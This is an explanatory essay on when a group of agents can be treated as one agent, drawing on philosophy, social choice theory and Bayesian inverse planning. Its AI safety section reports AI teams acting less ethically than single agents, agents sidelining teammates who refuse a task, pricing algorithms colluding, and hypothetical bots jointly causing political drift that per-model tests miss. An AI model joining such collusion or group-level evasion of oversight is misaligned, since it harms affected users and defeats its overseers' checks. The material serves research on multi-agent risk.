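# Inferring higher-level agents from the joint behaviour of their members

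## What it means to treat a group of agents as one agent

Some groups act together so consistently that an observer predicts them best by treating the whole group as one agent with a goal of its own. The usual example is a termite colony. Assuming that the colony aims to build a mound predicts much of its behaviour, whereas assuming the same of a single termite, which cannot build one, does little to predict its next move. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the colony to introduce *emergent agency*, meaning goals or capabilities that a group has but none of its members has alone. They focus on groups of AI systems, but people have long asked whether companies and states should be treated as single agents.

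People routinely say that a country wants a treaty or that a company has changed its strategy. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that such statements are approximations but still help people predict events. A group can be described this way even if it has no leader, like a school of fish avoiding a predator, or if its members want different things, like buyers and sellers in a market. An observer therefore can't rely on a chain of command or a common objective to identify these groups.

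Here, an *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a chess program. A *member* is one of the lower-level agents that make up a group, such as a player in a football team. A *higher-level agent* is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating the group as one agent, such as the termite colony. Jørgensen and colleagues call this a "collective agent", while the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit prefers "superagent" in *Hierarchical Agency*.

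### The intentional stance

These definitions come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked how people predict the behaviour of things in general. From what he called the physical stance, one works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the *intentional stance*, one instead treats the thing as a rational agent. Dennett's method, quoted in *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014), is to work out what the agent ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. Someone playing against a chess program does this without thinking about it, rather than tracing currents through the chip.

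Kulveit applies the same test to groups. In his post, written as a dialogue with the AI model Claude, he accepts a contrast between a random crowd and a corporation. Crowd physics and individual habits probably predict the crowd's behaviour better than treating it as an agent would, but it is often useful to model the corporation as having goals, strategies and beliefs about its market.

Most formal proposals start from this standard, largely because it turns a metaphysical question into one about predictive success. Hammond and colleagues ascribe goals to a system only when doing so helps with prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues extend the idea to groups and set aside the more demanding conditions that many philosophers impose, such as requiring members to form mental models of one another.

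One awkward consequence of this standard is that whether a group counts as an agent depends on the observer. Laurent Orseau and colleagues accept this in *Agents and Devices* (2018), where they compute the probability that a system is an agent from the point of view of an observer with particular prior knowledge. Another is that, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes, there is rarely only one reasonable way to treat a system as an agent.

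A third problem is triviality. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much an observer takes an agent to want it; a delivery robot might get 1 for a parcel delivered and 0 for a parcel lost. If the observer assigns every outcome the same number, anything the system does is optimal, so even a rock counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that this model is never wrong only because it predicts nothing specific. They therefore reserve "non-trivial agent" for agents that behave differently in at least two circumstances.

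Researchers disagree about how much a system must adapt to count as an agent, and therefore about whether to include thermostats. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* includes them, on the grounds that a theory of agency should not ignore simple systems even if sceptics are right that they lack something important. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) excludes them. It requires an agent to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and change its behaviour when that relationship changes. A thermostat fails the last condition because it would go on heating a hot room if it were wired backwards. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo ask whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing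 predictions.

The choice of definition matters for groups because a group that reaches the same result by a fixed routine, whatever happens around it, could pass a test of prediction in familiar conditions but fail a test of adaptation.

### Two robots and two sites

Suppose an observer watches two robots that each choose site A or site B in every round. Robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B in 45% of rounds, and they swap in another 45%, so they cover both sites in 90% of rounds. In the remaining 10%, they both choose the same site, A as often as B.

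The *trajectory* is the record of states and every member's actions over time. Here it is a list of rounds with the site each robot chose. The *joint policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each combination of the members' actions in each situation. Here it consists of four numbers, 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. Most of this information is lost when each robot is considered separately, because each simply goes to A in half of the rounds. Two robots that did so independently would cover both sites in 50% of rounds, but these robots do so in 90%, and the difference needs an explanation.

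In game theory, a *best response* is an action or policy that maximises an agent's expected utility, given what everything else does. If robot 2 wants both sites covered and robot 1 is going to A, then robot 2's best response is to go to B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. If both robots want both sites covered, one Nash equilibrium is for robot 1 always to go to A and robot 2 always to go to B, and another is the reverse.

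At least three arrangements would produce the four percentages:

- A single planner assigns both robots to sites, and in one round in ten one of the robots fails to carry out the order.
- Robot 1 leads, choosing a site at random. Robot 2 watches and takes the other site, but misjudges one round in ten.
- Both robots read a beacon that shows red or green at random. On red, robot 1 goes to A and robot 2 to B; on green they do the opposite. In one round in ten, one of them misreads the colour.

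The pair may be one planner, a leader with a follower, or two robots reading the same signal. In all three cases, an observer who assumes that the pair "wants" both sites covered will be right nine times out of ten. It remains an open question whether the differences between these cases affect whether the pair counts as one agent.

### Correlation, coordination and collusion

Several kinds of joint behaviour are easy to mistake for a higher-level agent. The weakest is correlation. Two strangers who open their umbrellas at the same moment are responding to the same rain. Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated only if information reaches the systems that make them, but this information can come from a common cause as well as from a message. They treat correlation as necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together.

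Coordination requires more, because the agents fit their actions to one another, but it can still be very simple. Hammond and colleagues explain that if all the agents have the same preferences, one of them can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. An observer may well be able to treat such a group as one agent, but no new goal has emerged, because every member already had the group's goal.

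A common goal also doesn't guarantee coordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two models were on the same road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Each member of a group can also be perfectly rational without the group making sense as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues use a textbook game in which two people want to spend the evening together. One prefers the opera (2 points to her, 1 to him), the other prefers football (2 to him, 1 to her), and both get nothing if they end up apart. The game has three Nash equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to football, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they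 end up apart on five evenings out of nine, and each averages 2/3 of a point, less than the 1 point they would get from an evening together at the other's favourite. Each person is playing a best response, but a single planner who cared about either of them, and wished the other no harm, would never choose these strategies.

Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, but Hammond and colleagues apply the word to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their example is the German petrol market, where the adoption of pricing algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. The higher margins harm drivers, but they don't establish that the two sellers' algorithms form one agent. Each algorithm might have learned separately that high prices are profitable as long as the other keeps its prices high too.

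### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

A group can show emergent behaviour without being an agent. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) define emergence in terms of specifications, which are statements of what a system should do. Emergence occurs when every member meets its own specification but the group violates the one its designer had in mind. In one of their test cases, two simulated agents must pass through the same bottleneck to reach targets on opposite sides, but they learn their routes separately and meet only afterwards. If two such agents block each other, the blockage is a property of the pair, but it would be odd to say that the pair was trying to get stuck.

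Hammond and colleagues divide emergent agency into emergent capabilities and emergent goals. An emergent capability is something the group can do but no member can do alone. In their example, three narrow AI tools plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Connected to one another, the tools might design dangerous compounds. An emergent goal is an objective we can use to predict what the group does but can't reasonably ascribe to any member. Their example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwelcome content, but together they push users' political views steadily in one direction.

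A group might pursue a goal it has no means of achieving, or have a capability it never uses. A single success can demonstrate a capability, but a goal shows up only as a pattern across many situations. In the example of the moderation bots, a steady political drift might be the group's goal or a side effect of pursuing engagement. Both examples are hypothetical, and Hammond and colleagues said in 2025 that they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

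### What checks on single agents can miss

The question matters for AI safety because developers mostly test models one at a time to see whether each is *aligned*, meaning that it acts according to the values and preferences of the people it works for. If a goal belongs only to the group, every member can pass these tests. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly argues that well-aligned models can jointly produce outcomes that no single model learned to avoid.

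There is good evidence for the general worry that groups behave differently from their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average across 12 business tasks, teams of AI agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), gave a single agent and a team of nine one of these tasks, building a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point.

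Even so, the group may not have a goal. Shen and colleagues found that when some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and passed their contributions to agents who were still taking part. This could be an organisation working around its objectors to get what it wants, or it could equally be a series of local decisions to write to whoever replies. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their assigned modules and left the safety of the whole system to somebody else. That is closer to a group with nobody in charge than to a group with a bad goal of its own. Appointing one agent to look after safety helped in these teams, but it might do little against a group that was pursuing its own goal.

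Testing agents inside a group is not enough if the test still measures only individual behaviour. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents on a reward for the whole collective and then ran safety evaluations. No agent joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. These results are reassuring about the individual members, but they don't show what the collective is aiming at when no single step looks like something to refuse.

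### How many groups there are to check

Even with a reliable test for one group, an investigator would have to decide which groups to test. Three agents can form four groups of two or more (three pairs and the trio). Ten agents can form 1,013, which is the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets minus the empty one and the ten with a single agent. If the investigator wants to know how all ten agents divide up, with each in exactly one group or on its own, there are 115,975 possible partitions. For twenty agents, there are about a million possible groups and about 52 trillion partitions.

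Testing many groups takes computing time and also produces false positives. If none of the 1,013 groups is a higher-level agent, and the test wrongly flags an ordinary group 5% of the time, it will flag about 51 of them on average.

Knowing who can talk to whom shortens the list less than one would hope. In the nine-agent sepsis team, the eight coders had no direct channel to one another, but they shared a workspace and all ran on the same model, so a common cause could link their choices without any message passing between them.

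## Philosophical and social-choice arguments about group agents

An observer who doesn't know whether a planner, a leader or a beacon coordinates the two robots can still accurately predict that they will cover both sites. Philosophers disagree about whether this predictability is enough to call the pair an agent. Some look for states that function as the group's own beliefs and desires, some for a particular pattern of intentions among the members, and some for behaviour that makes sense as that of one rational agent.

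### What would make a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the conditions for being an agent, then ask whether a group can meet them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their view that an agent must have representational states such as beliefs, motivational states such as desires, and a capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit think companies, trade unions, governments and churches can meet these conditions.

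One of their examples is a robot that seems to want cylinders to be upright. An observer can check by knocking one over and watching what the robot does. An observer can check a university department's library team the same way, by leaving a book on a table and seeing whether the team puts it back on the right shelf.

An observer can describe almost any group as wanting whatever it brings about, so passing one check is not enough. Humanity is warming the planet, for instance, and supposing that it intends to would predict some of its behaviour. List and Pettit exclude most such cases by requiring that an agent's attitudes track the facts and fit together, and that the agent acts on them. For example, humanity also closes coal plants, which would make little sense if it intended to warm the planet.

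In later work, Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice and a capacity for commitment. An observer who required all five would probably exclude termite colonies, because they have nothing like a spokesperson.

Michael Bratman starts from the members and asks when people share an intention, such as painting a house together. In his account, each person intends that the two of them paint the house, and that they do so because of both their intentions. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together, so someone determined to paint the walls red whatever the other wants does not share the intention. All of this is common knowledge between them.

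Each person's intention also depends on the other person's intention continuing. For piano movers, the reason may be feasibility, since neither can move the piano alone. For Romeo and Juliet it is desire, and for people who have exchanged assurances it is obligation.

Observers can look for some of the effects of intentions, even though they can't see the intentions themselves. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* discusses Bratman's theory, including a condition of mutual responsiveness, which requires members to adjust to one another in ways that track their shared end. For example, if one of two piano movers slips, the other should take more of the weight.

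Bratman's account does not require people who act together to form a further agent. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* argues that the capacity individuals use to organise their own activities over time, with certain additions, is enough for small-scale cooperation. Whether shared agency reduces to individual agency in this way is a central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*. Two people could therefore satisfy Bratman's conditions even if modelling them as one agent is not useful. A termite colony could also be a higher-level agent even though no termite intends that "we" build a mound.

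Deborah Tollefsen applies the intentional stance to the group itself. In *Interpreting Organizations*, she argues that something is an intentional agent if and only if others can interpret it as one, and that organisations meet this condition. She requires an agent to be predictable and also to have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and can bear authority and responsibility. According to a review of her book *Groups as Agents*, the interpreter assumes that the agent can assess whether its attitudes are consistent and true, then ascribes the attitudes that a rational agent ought to have. Tollefsen also follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in expecting an agent to produce language that others can interpret.

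In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), Tollefsen argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents. The obvious alternative is to treat statements such as "the Federal Reserve believes rates should stay low" as useful fictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* says that this view has not appealed to philosophers in the field, partly because lawsuits against tobacco companies seem to presuppose that the companies really have intentions. This reason is weak, because a court can have practical grounds for holding a company liable whether or not the company really has intentions. A reliable fiction would also be just as useful for predicting what a group will do.

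These accounts classify the robots differently. A central planner stores a goal and information about the sites and acts on both, as List and Pettit require, although one might then say that the planner is the agent and the robots are its tools. When robot 1 leads, robot 2 responds to it but robot 1 does not respond to robot 2, so mutual responsiveness is missing. When both follow the beacon, neither responds to the other. Tollefsen's full account excludes all three cases unless the pair can also deliberate and speak, while a test based only on prediction gives the same result for all three.

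### Telling groups apart from the outside

Interpretivists like Tollefsen judge agency by outward behaviour, while functionalists also consider the internal states that produce it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke argued against relying on behaviour alone, using the example of a human body that has no brain and whose nerves are controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The intentional stance predicts this body's behaviour as well as anyone else's, even though the body is a puppet.

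Groups add a further difficulty because two groups can have exactly the same members. Suppose a philosophy department fills its committees by lot, and the same five people end up on the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. The teaching committee decides to hide alarm clocks around the department as a prank. Outsiders who see the five people buying and hiding clocks can't tell from this which committee is acting. The five know because they were at the meeting where the committee made the decision.

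An interpretivist can reply that the teaching committee would admit it if someone asked, so its dispositions settle the matter. Critics answer with a more elaborate case, in which the two committees meet together and toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. Either way, both cease to exist immediately, so nobody can question them afterwards, and nobody could have known beforehand how the coin would land. An interpretivist could say that there is no fact about which committee intended what, but the people in the room would disagree.

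Unlike the coin toss, the prank is a realistic example. The count of 1,013 possible groups among ten agents holds only if each set of members forms at most one group. If the same agents can form two groups with different goals, an investigator may need records of their internal discussions to tell which group is acting.

### Votes that cycle

Even an observer who knows exactly what every member wants may find that the group has no coherent preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described the standard example in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank three options:

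| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

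What the group chooses then depends on the order of the votes. If it first decides between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. Anyone who watched only one of these sequences could easily conclude that the group most wanted the option it ended up with.

If each of the three voters is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. Real preferences are rarely this random. If the options lie on a line, like low, medium and high spending, and voters like an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting with an odd number of voters never cycles. In the table, if B is the middle option, voter 3 breaks this pattern by ranking both extremes above it.

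More elaborate voting rules do not remove the problem in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any rule must copy one voter's strict preferences if it meets three conditions for every possible set of rankings. The conditions are that the rule produces a consistent group ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two.

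### Judges who contradict themselves together

Combining members' beliefs can also produce inconsistencies. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty (p) and whether he broke it (q). He is liable only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

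In the discursive dilemma, a court whose judges are each consistent can still find, by majority vote on each question, that a defendant had a duty and broke it but is not liable. List and Pettit showed in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting, because no rule can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all members equally, treat all propositions alike, and always return complete and consistent judgments.

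A court can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict from them. It would then find the defendant liable, even though two of its three judges think he is not. List and Pettit take cases like this to show how a group can have an attitude to a question that does not simply reflect its members' attitudes to it.

They also suggest that an observer can look for groups that stand by their earlier decisions even when most members now dislike the result. Suppose a committee accepts p in March and q in April, but in May most members reject "p and q". A majority vote would then contradict the earlier decisions, so a committee that reasons as a unit will accept "p and q" anyway. To recognise this, the observer needs to know what the members privately think and must rule out that one powerful member wanted that result all along.

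Votes may not reveal those private opinions. If judge 2 mainly wants the defendant to win, she can vote "no" on the duty even though she believes he had one. The court then rejects p by two votes to one and finds him not liable. An observer who assumes the votes are sincere will see a consistent court and miss the underlying disagreement.

### When a group maximises a weighted sum

Counting votes ignores how strongly members prefer one option to another. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used the risks that people would accept as a measure of this strength. For example, if someone is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's utility lies halfway between the utilities of A and C.

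His theorem concerns lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities, and rests on three assumptions:

- Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility. This requires a complete and consistent ranking in which no outcome is infinitely better than another. It also requires independence: if a member prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z doesn't reverse the preference.
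- The group's ranking of lotteries meets the same requirements.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

The weights can all be positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the reverse.

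The proof starts from the third assumption, which makes the group indifferent between two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility. The group's utility therefore depends only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of their two utilities, and must also give the group the average of its two. A function that preserves averages like this is a weighted sum plus a constant.

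The theorem doesn't show that real groups behave this way, because it assumes that the group has coherent preferences, which Condorcet's three voters lack. A group will act on one weighted sum if a central planner applies fixed weights to the members' interests, or if the members agree on the weights, know one another's utilities and can enforce the agreement. It will also do so if its members share one utility function and choose the best joint plan.

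The requirement is weak for a single decision. If the members can use lotteries and choose an option where no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off, some set of weights always makes their choice optimal. Evidence that a group has stable goals therefore has to come from several decisions. An observer could estimate the weights from some of them and check whether the same weights predict the rest. The weights mean little on their own, since doubling a member's utilities and halving her weight leaves every choice unchanged.

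Different beliefs complicate this further. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, Bob thinks 10%, and they start with equal influence. Each would expect to gain from a bet that gives Alice more influence if it rains and Bob more if it stays dry. Andrew Critch found that when agents negotiate a common policy, efficient agreements shift influence in this way towards whoever predicted better. If it rained, Alice would have 90% of the influence and Bob 10%. The group would then appear to have changed its goal, though both members were still following their original agreement.

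Harsanyi's third assumption also rules out one kind of emergent goal. In Hammond and colleagues' example of moderation bots, no bot cares where users' political views end up. A group that satisfied the theorem's assumptions would also be indifferent, except where political views affected engagement or unwelcome content. If the bots as a group pursued political drift for its own sake, no weighted sum of their utilities would describe the group.

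### Groups as the same kind of thing as their members

Harsanyi's theorem treats a group as the same kind of thing as its members, because it assumes that both maximise expected utility. Kulveit similarly wants a theory of *hierarchical agency*, his term for agents composed of other agents, to represent groups and members as the same type of mathematical object, so that it also applies to groups of groups. He gives an example of a theory that fails this requirement, in which agents vote and the result is a contract, which is not an agent.

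He also wants the theory to represent something like goals and beliefs, and to be expressive enough for real situations, such as conflicts between a group and its members, groups that gain agency at their members' expense, and companies that want their employees to be more loyal. A weighted sum of the employees' utilities could represent the company's goal of loyalty only if at least one employee cared about loyalty or something it affected.

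Kulveit thinks no existing theory meets all his requirements, and he admits he has no satisfactory answer to what makes some collections of agents a superagent. He sees promise in *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that describes both beliefs and goals as predictions. When a prediction doesn't match the world, an agent can either revise the prediction or act to change the world. Its goals are the predictions it keeps and acts to make true.

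A commenter on his post proposed a formal test in which a group has "collective intent" if its joint choice is the single best option for some utility function and some beliefs about the world. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each player alone could have intent, for example if she believes that the other would exploit any fixed choice. But the pair can't have collective intent if there is nothing else to be uncertain about, because their tosses produce each of the four combinations of heads and tails a quarter of the time, and the average of the four utilities is never higher than the highest of them.

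This test is probably too strict. The two robots would also fail it, because always sending robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B covers both sites at least as often as swapping does. Swapping is therefore never the single best option, however well coordinated the robots are.

In 2025, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a theory he calls *coalitional agency*, in which agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and those consist of smaller ones still. He argues against expected utility maximisation as a model of single agents because it separates goals from beliefs, though both rely on the same concepts, and because it has trouble with agents that act on habits learned by trial and error. He also argues against it as a model of groups, starting with an example about cake.

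Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and that two cakes are twice as good as one. They have ten cakes and form a group that gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. Giving Alice everything scores 6, giving Bob everything scores 4, and an even split or a coin toss for all ten cakes scores 5, so Alice gets all the cakes. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so the smallest bribe could tip the decision, and no other weights make the group strictly prefer a fair split either.

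Ngo also thinks such a group would struggle to stay together. Members have to report their utilities and may lie, and whoever loses a coin toss has a strong incentive to back out. He suggests that members instead agree on a procedure that gives each a reason to take part honestly, such as "I cut, you choose". A procedure also covers decisions they did not foresee.

Three commenters on his post disagreed. One pointed out that someone who values cake this way would accept a deal that gave slightly more than twice as many cakes in half of all cases and nothing in the rest. Alice and Bob should therefore agree to give the cake to whoever is easier to supply. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities splits the cakes between them. With utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give five each, and weights of 0.6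 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9 and Bob about 3.1.

Another commenter argued that two merging AIs should not accept a deal if another would be better for both. The deals that meet this condition are those that produce an expected utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to choose which one. A third questioned whether coalitions need a special theory, since an individual agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want.

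Ngo replied to the first commenter that Alice and Bob would each exaggerate the cost of supplying them, that the loser would defect, and that Alice's friends could sell cake more cheaply on condition that she gets to eat it. Both sides may be right about different groups. The argument for a weighted sum works when members know one another's utilities and can make binding deals. Ngo is worried about groups whose members can't do either.

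Ngo's own proposal has Kulveit's problem with contracts, because "I cut, you choose" is a procedure with no beliefs or goals. To solve this, Ngo tentatively proposes a more complicated procedure in which members bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. The market prices would serve as the group's beliefs and the outcome of the vote as its goals. He conjectures that rational members bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this, but he has no proof and describes the work as vague.

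The two pictures predict different behaviour. A group that maximises a fixed weighted sum should make the same choice however the decision is organised, unless the members care about the procedure itself. In a group that relies on "I cut, you choose", changing who cuts can change who gets what.

### Is the agent only in the observer's description?

All these accounts might be looking for something that is not in the group at all. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, meaning a set of choices that the observer makes first. They consider four properties that an agent needs:

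- **A boundary.** A person with a stick might be one system or two, depending on what they are doing.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** The answer can change with the variables that the observer puts into a causal model.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock the goal of rolling downhill.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule does.

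Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is especially hard to draw for groups. For example, an investigator of the nine-agent sepsis team has to decide whether the shared workspace belongs to the team or to its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about measuring goals. They discuss a measure that scores a mouse as more directed towards cheese the better an observer can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese. They ask whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now or an end to hunger. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse wherever it goes. Random wandering then works as well as any other strategy, so whether the mouse "seeks"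 the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

Adding a second mouse makes the analysis harder. If the mice race for the cheese and move at the same time, each one's best move depends on the other's, so an observer can't analyse them separately. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems by looking for Nash equilibria, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits measurement in practice but doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

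Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. The evidence is narrow, though, because the networks were very simple and the classifier was given only raw weights. Other researchers have looked for goals in a network's activations, the values it computes while running.

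Even if frames are unavoidable, a claim made within a frame can still be wrong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once two people agree to measure a train's speed relative to the ground, one of them can be wrong about it. Suppose an observer treats the two robots as one system, records only which sites they visit, and tests whether the pair aims to cover both. In ten rounds, they cover both sites nine times. A model that gives them a 90% chance of doing so in each round makes that record about 40 times more probable than a model in which each robot chooses its site by tossing its own fair coin. Once the observer has made these choices, that ratio doesn't depend on which description of the robots anyone prefers.

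Abel and colleagues allow for this reply when they suggest predictive power as one way to choose between frames. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

New situations can settle some of the ambiguity about goals. "Cover A and B" and "stay apart" predict the same behaviour when there are only two sites. If someone opens a third site, C, a pair that wants A and B covered should ignore it, while a pair that only wants to stay apart may start using it. Some ambiguity will survive any finite number of such tests, and no test can show whether observers ought to be interested in sites at all.

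The reply holds only if observers fix the frame before they see the results. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each group could have any number of goals, so someone who chooses the group and the goal afterwards will always find a good fit. A fairer test is to choose both using one part of the record and measure how well they predict the rest.

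## Inferring a shared plan from observed trajectories

An observer who has only a record of behaviour can compare explanations of it by working out how probable each one makes the record. When the explanations are goals, cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning*. It reverses planning by starting from the actions and looking for a goal that would have produced them. *AutoToM* (2025), which describes a program for inferring mental states from behaviour, traces the method to a 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues.

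### From one agent's actions to its goal

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, five steps from a charger at the left end and five steps from a shelf at the right end. The observer first lists the goals the robot might have and gives each a prior probability, say 50% for the charger and 50% for the shelf.

The next step is to work out how a robot with each goal would behave. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common rule for this, in which an action is more probable the less it costs to reach the goal after taking it:

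P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of action) / (sum of exp(−β × cost) over all actions)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and when β is very high, it almost always makes the best choice. If the robot's goal is the shelf, a step to the right leaves four steps to go and a step to the left leaves six. With β = 1, the robot then steps right with a probability of 88%. If its goal is the charger, that probability is 12%.

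Finally, the observer uses Bayes' rule to weigh the goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first action | goal) × P(second action | goal) × …

After one step to the right, the probability of the shelf rises from 50% to 88%. Each further step to the right multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so after three steps the odds are about 400 to 1. If the third step goes left instead, the probability falls back to 88%.

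Agents act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. If the robot mistakenly thinks the shelf is on the left, a step to the left is evidence that it wants the shelf. Observers therefore often infer goals and beliefs together, which greatly increases the number of explanations to compare. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares them by the difference in their log-likelihoods. This turns the long product of probabilities into a running sum, to which each new action and change of belief adds a term.

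The observer also has to decide which mental states to include in the model. *AutoToM* automates this decision by proposing a model and then adjusting it. With a group, the observer also has to choose how many planners to include.

### One planner or several

In the simplest group model, a single planner has a utility function for the whole group and treats each combination of the members' actions as one action. In rival models, each member plans for itself. Each row below gives the probabilities that one model assigns to the four joint actions of the two robots that choose between sites A and B.

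| Model | 1 at A, 2 at B | 1 at B, 2 at A | Both at A | Both at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One planner, 10% failures | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leader, and follower who succeeds 90% of the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

As before, nine successes in ten rounds favour the planner over the coin tosses by a factor of about 40. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and the single failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8⁹ × 0.2. An observer who started with even odds would give the planner a probability of 97.5%.

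The observer loses that confidence after considering that one robot might lead and the other follow. Robot 1 goes to A half the time, and robot 2 then goes to B nine times in ten, so the probability of this outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other entries in the row are calculated the same way. All four match the planner's, so the likelihood ratio between the planner and the leader is exactly 1. A beacon that both robots read also gives the same four numbers. If the observer starts with 25% on each of the four explanations, after ten rounds the observer assigns about 33% each to the planner, the leader and the beacon, and less than 1% to the coin tosses.

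More rounds don't break the tie. After 100 rounds with 90 successes, the ratio of the planner to the coin tosses is about 10¹⁶, but the other three are still tied. A more detailed record might separate them. For example, if robot 2 never sets off until robot 1 has chosen, a leader seems more likely, although a planner could also send its orders one at a time. Covering robot 2's camera would be a better test, because it would disrupt a follower but not a robot that takes orders by radio.

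The ratio of 40 is evidence that something coordinates the robots, but it is weaker evidence about what each of them wants. Suppose both robots want both sites covered but can't communicate. If each tosses a fair coin to choose a site, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by favouring one site. Each of their four joint actions then has a probability of 0.25, the same as for two robots with no goal.

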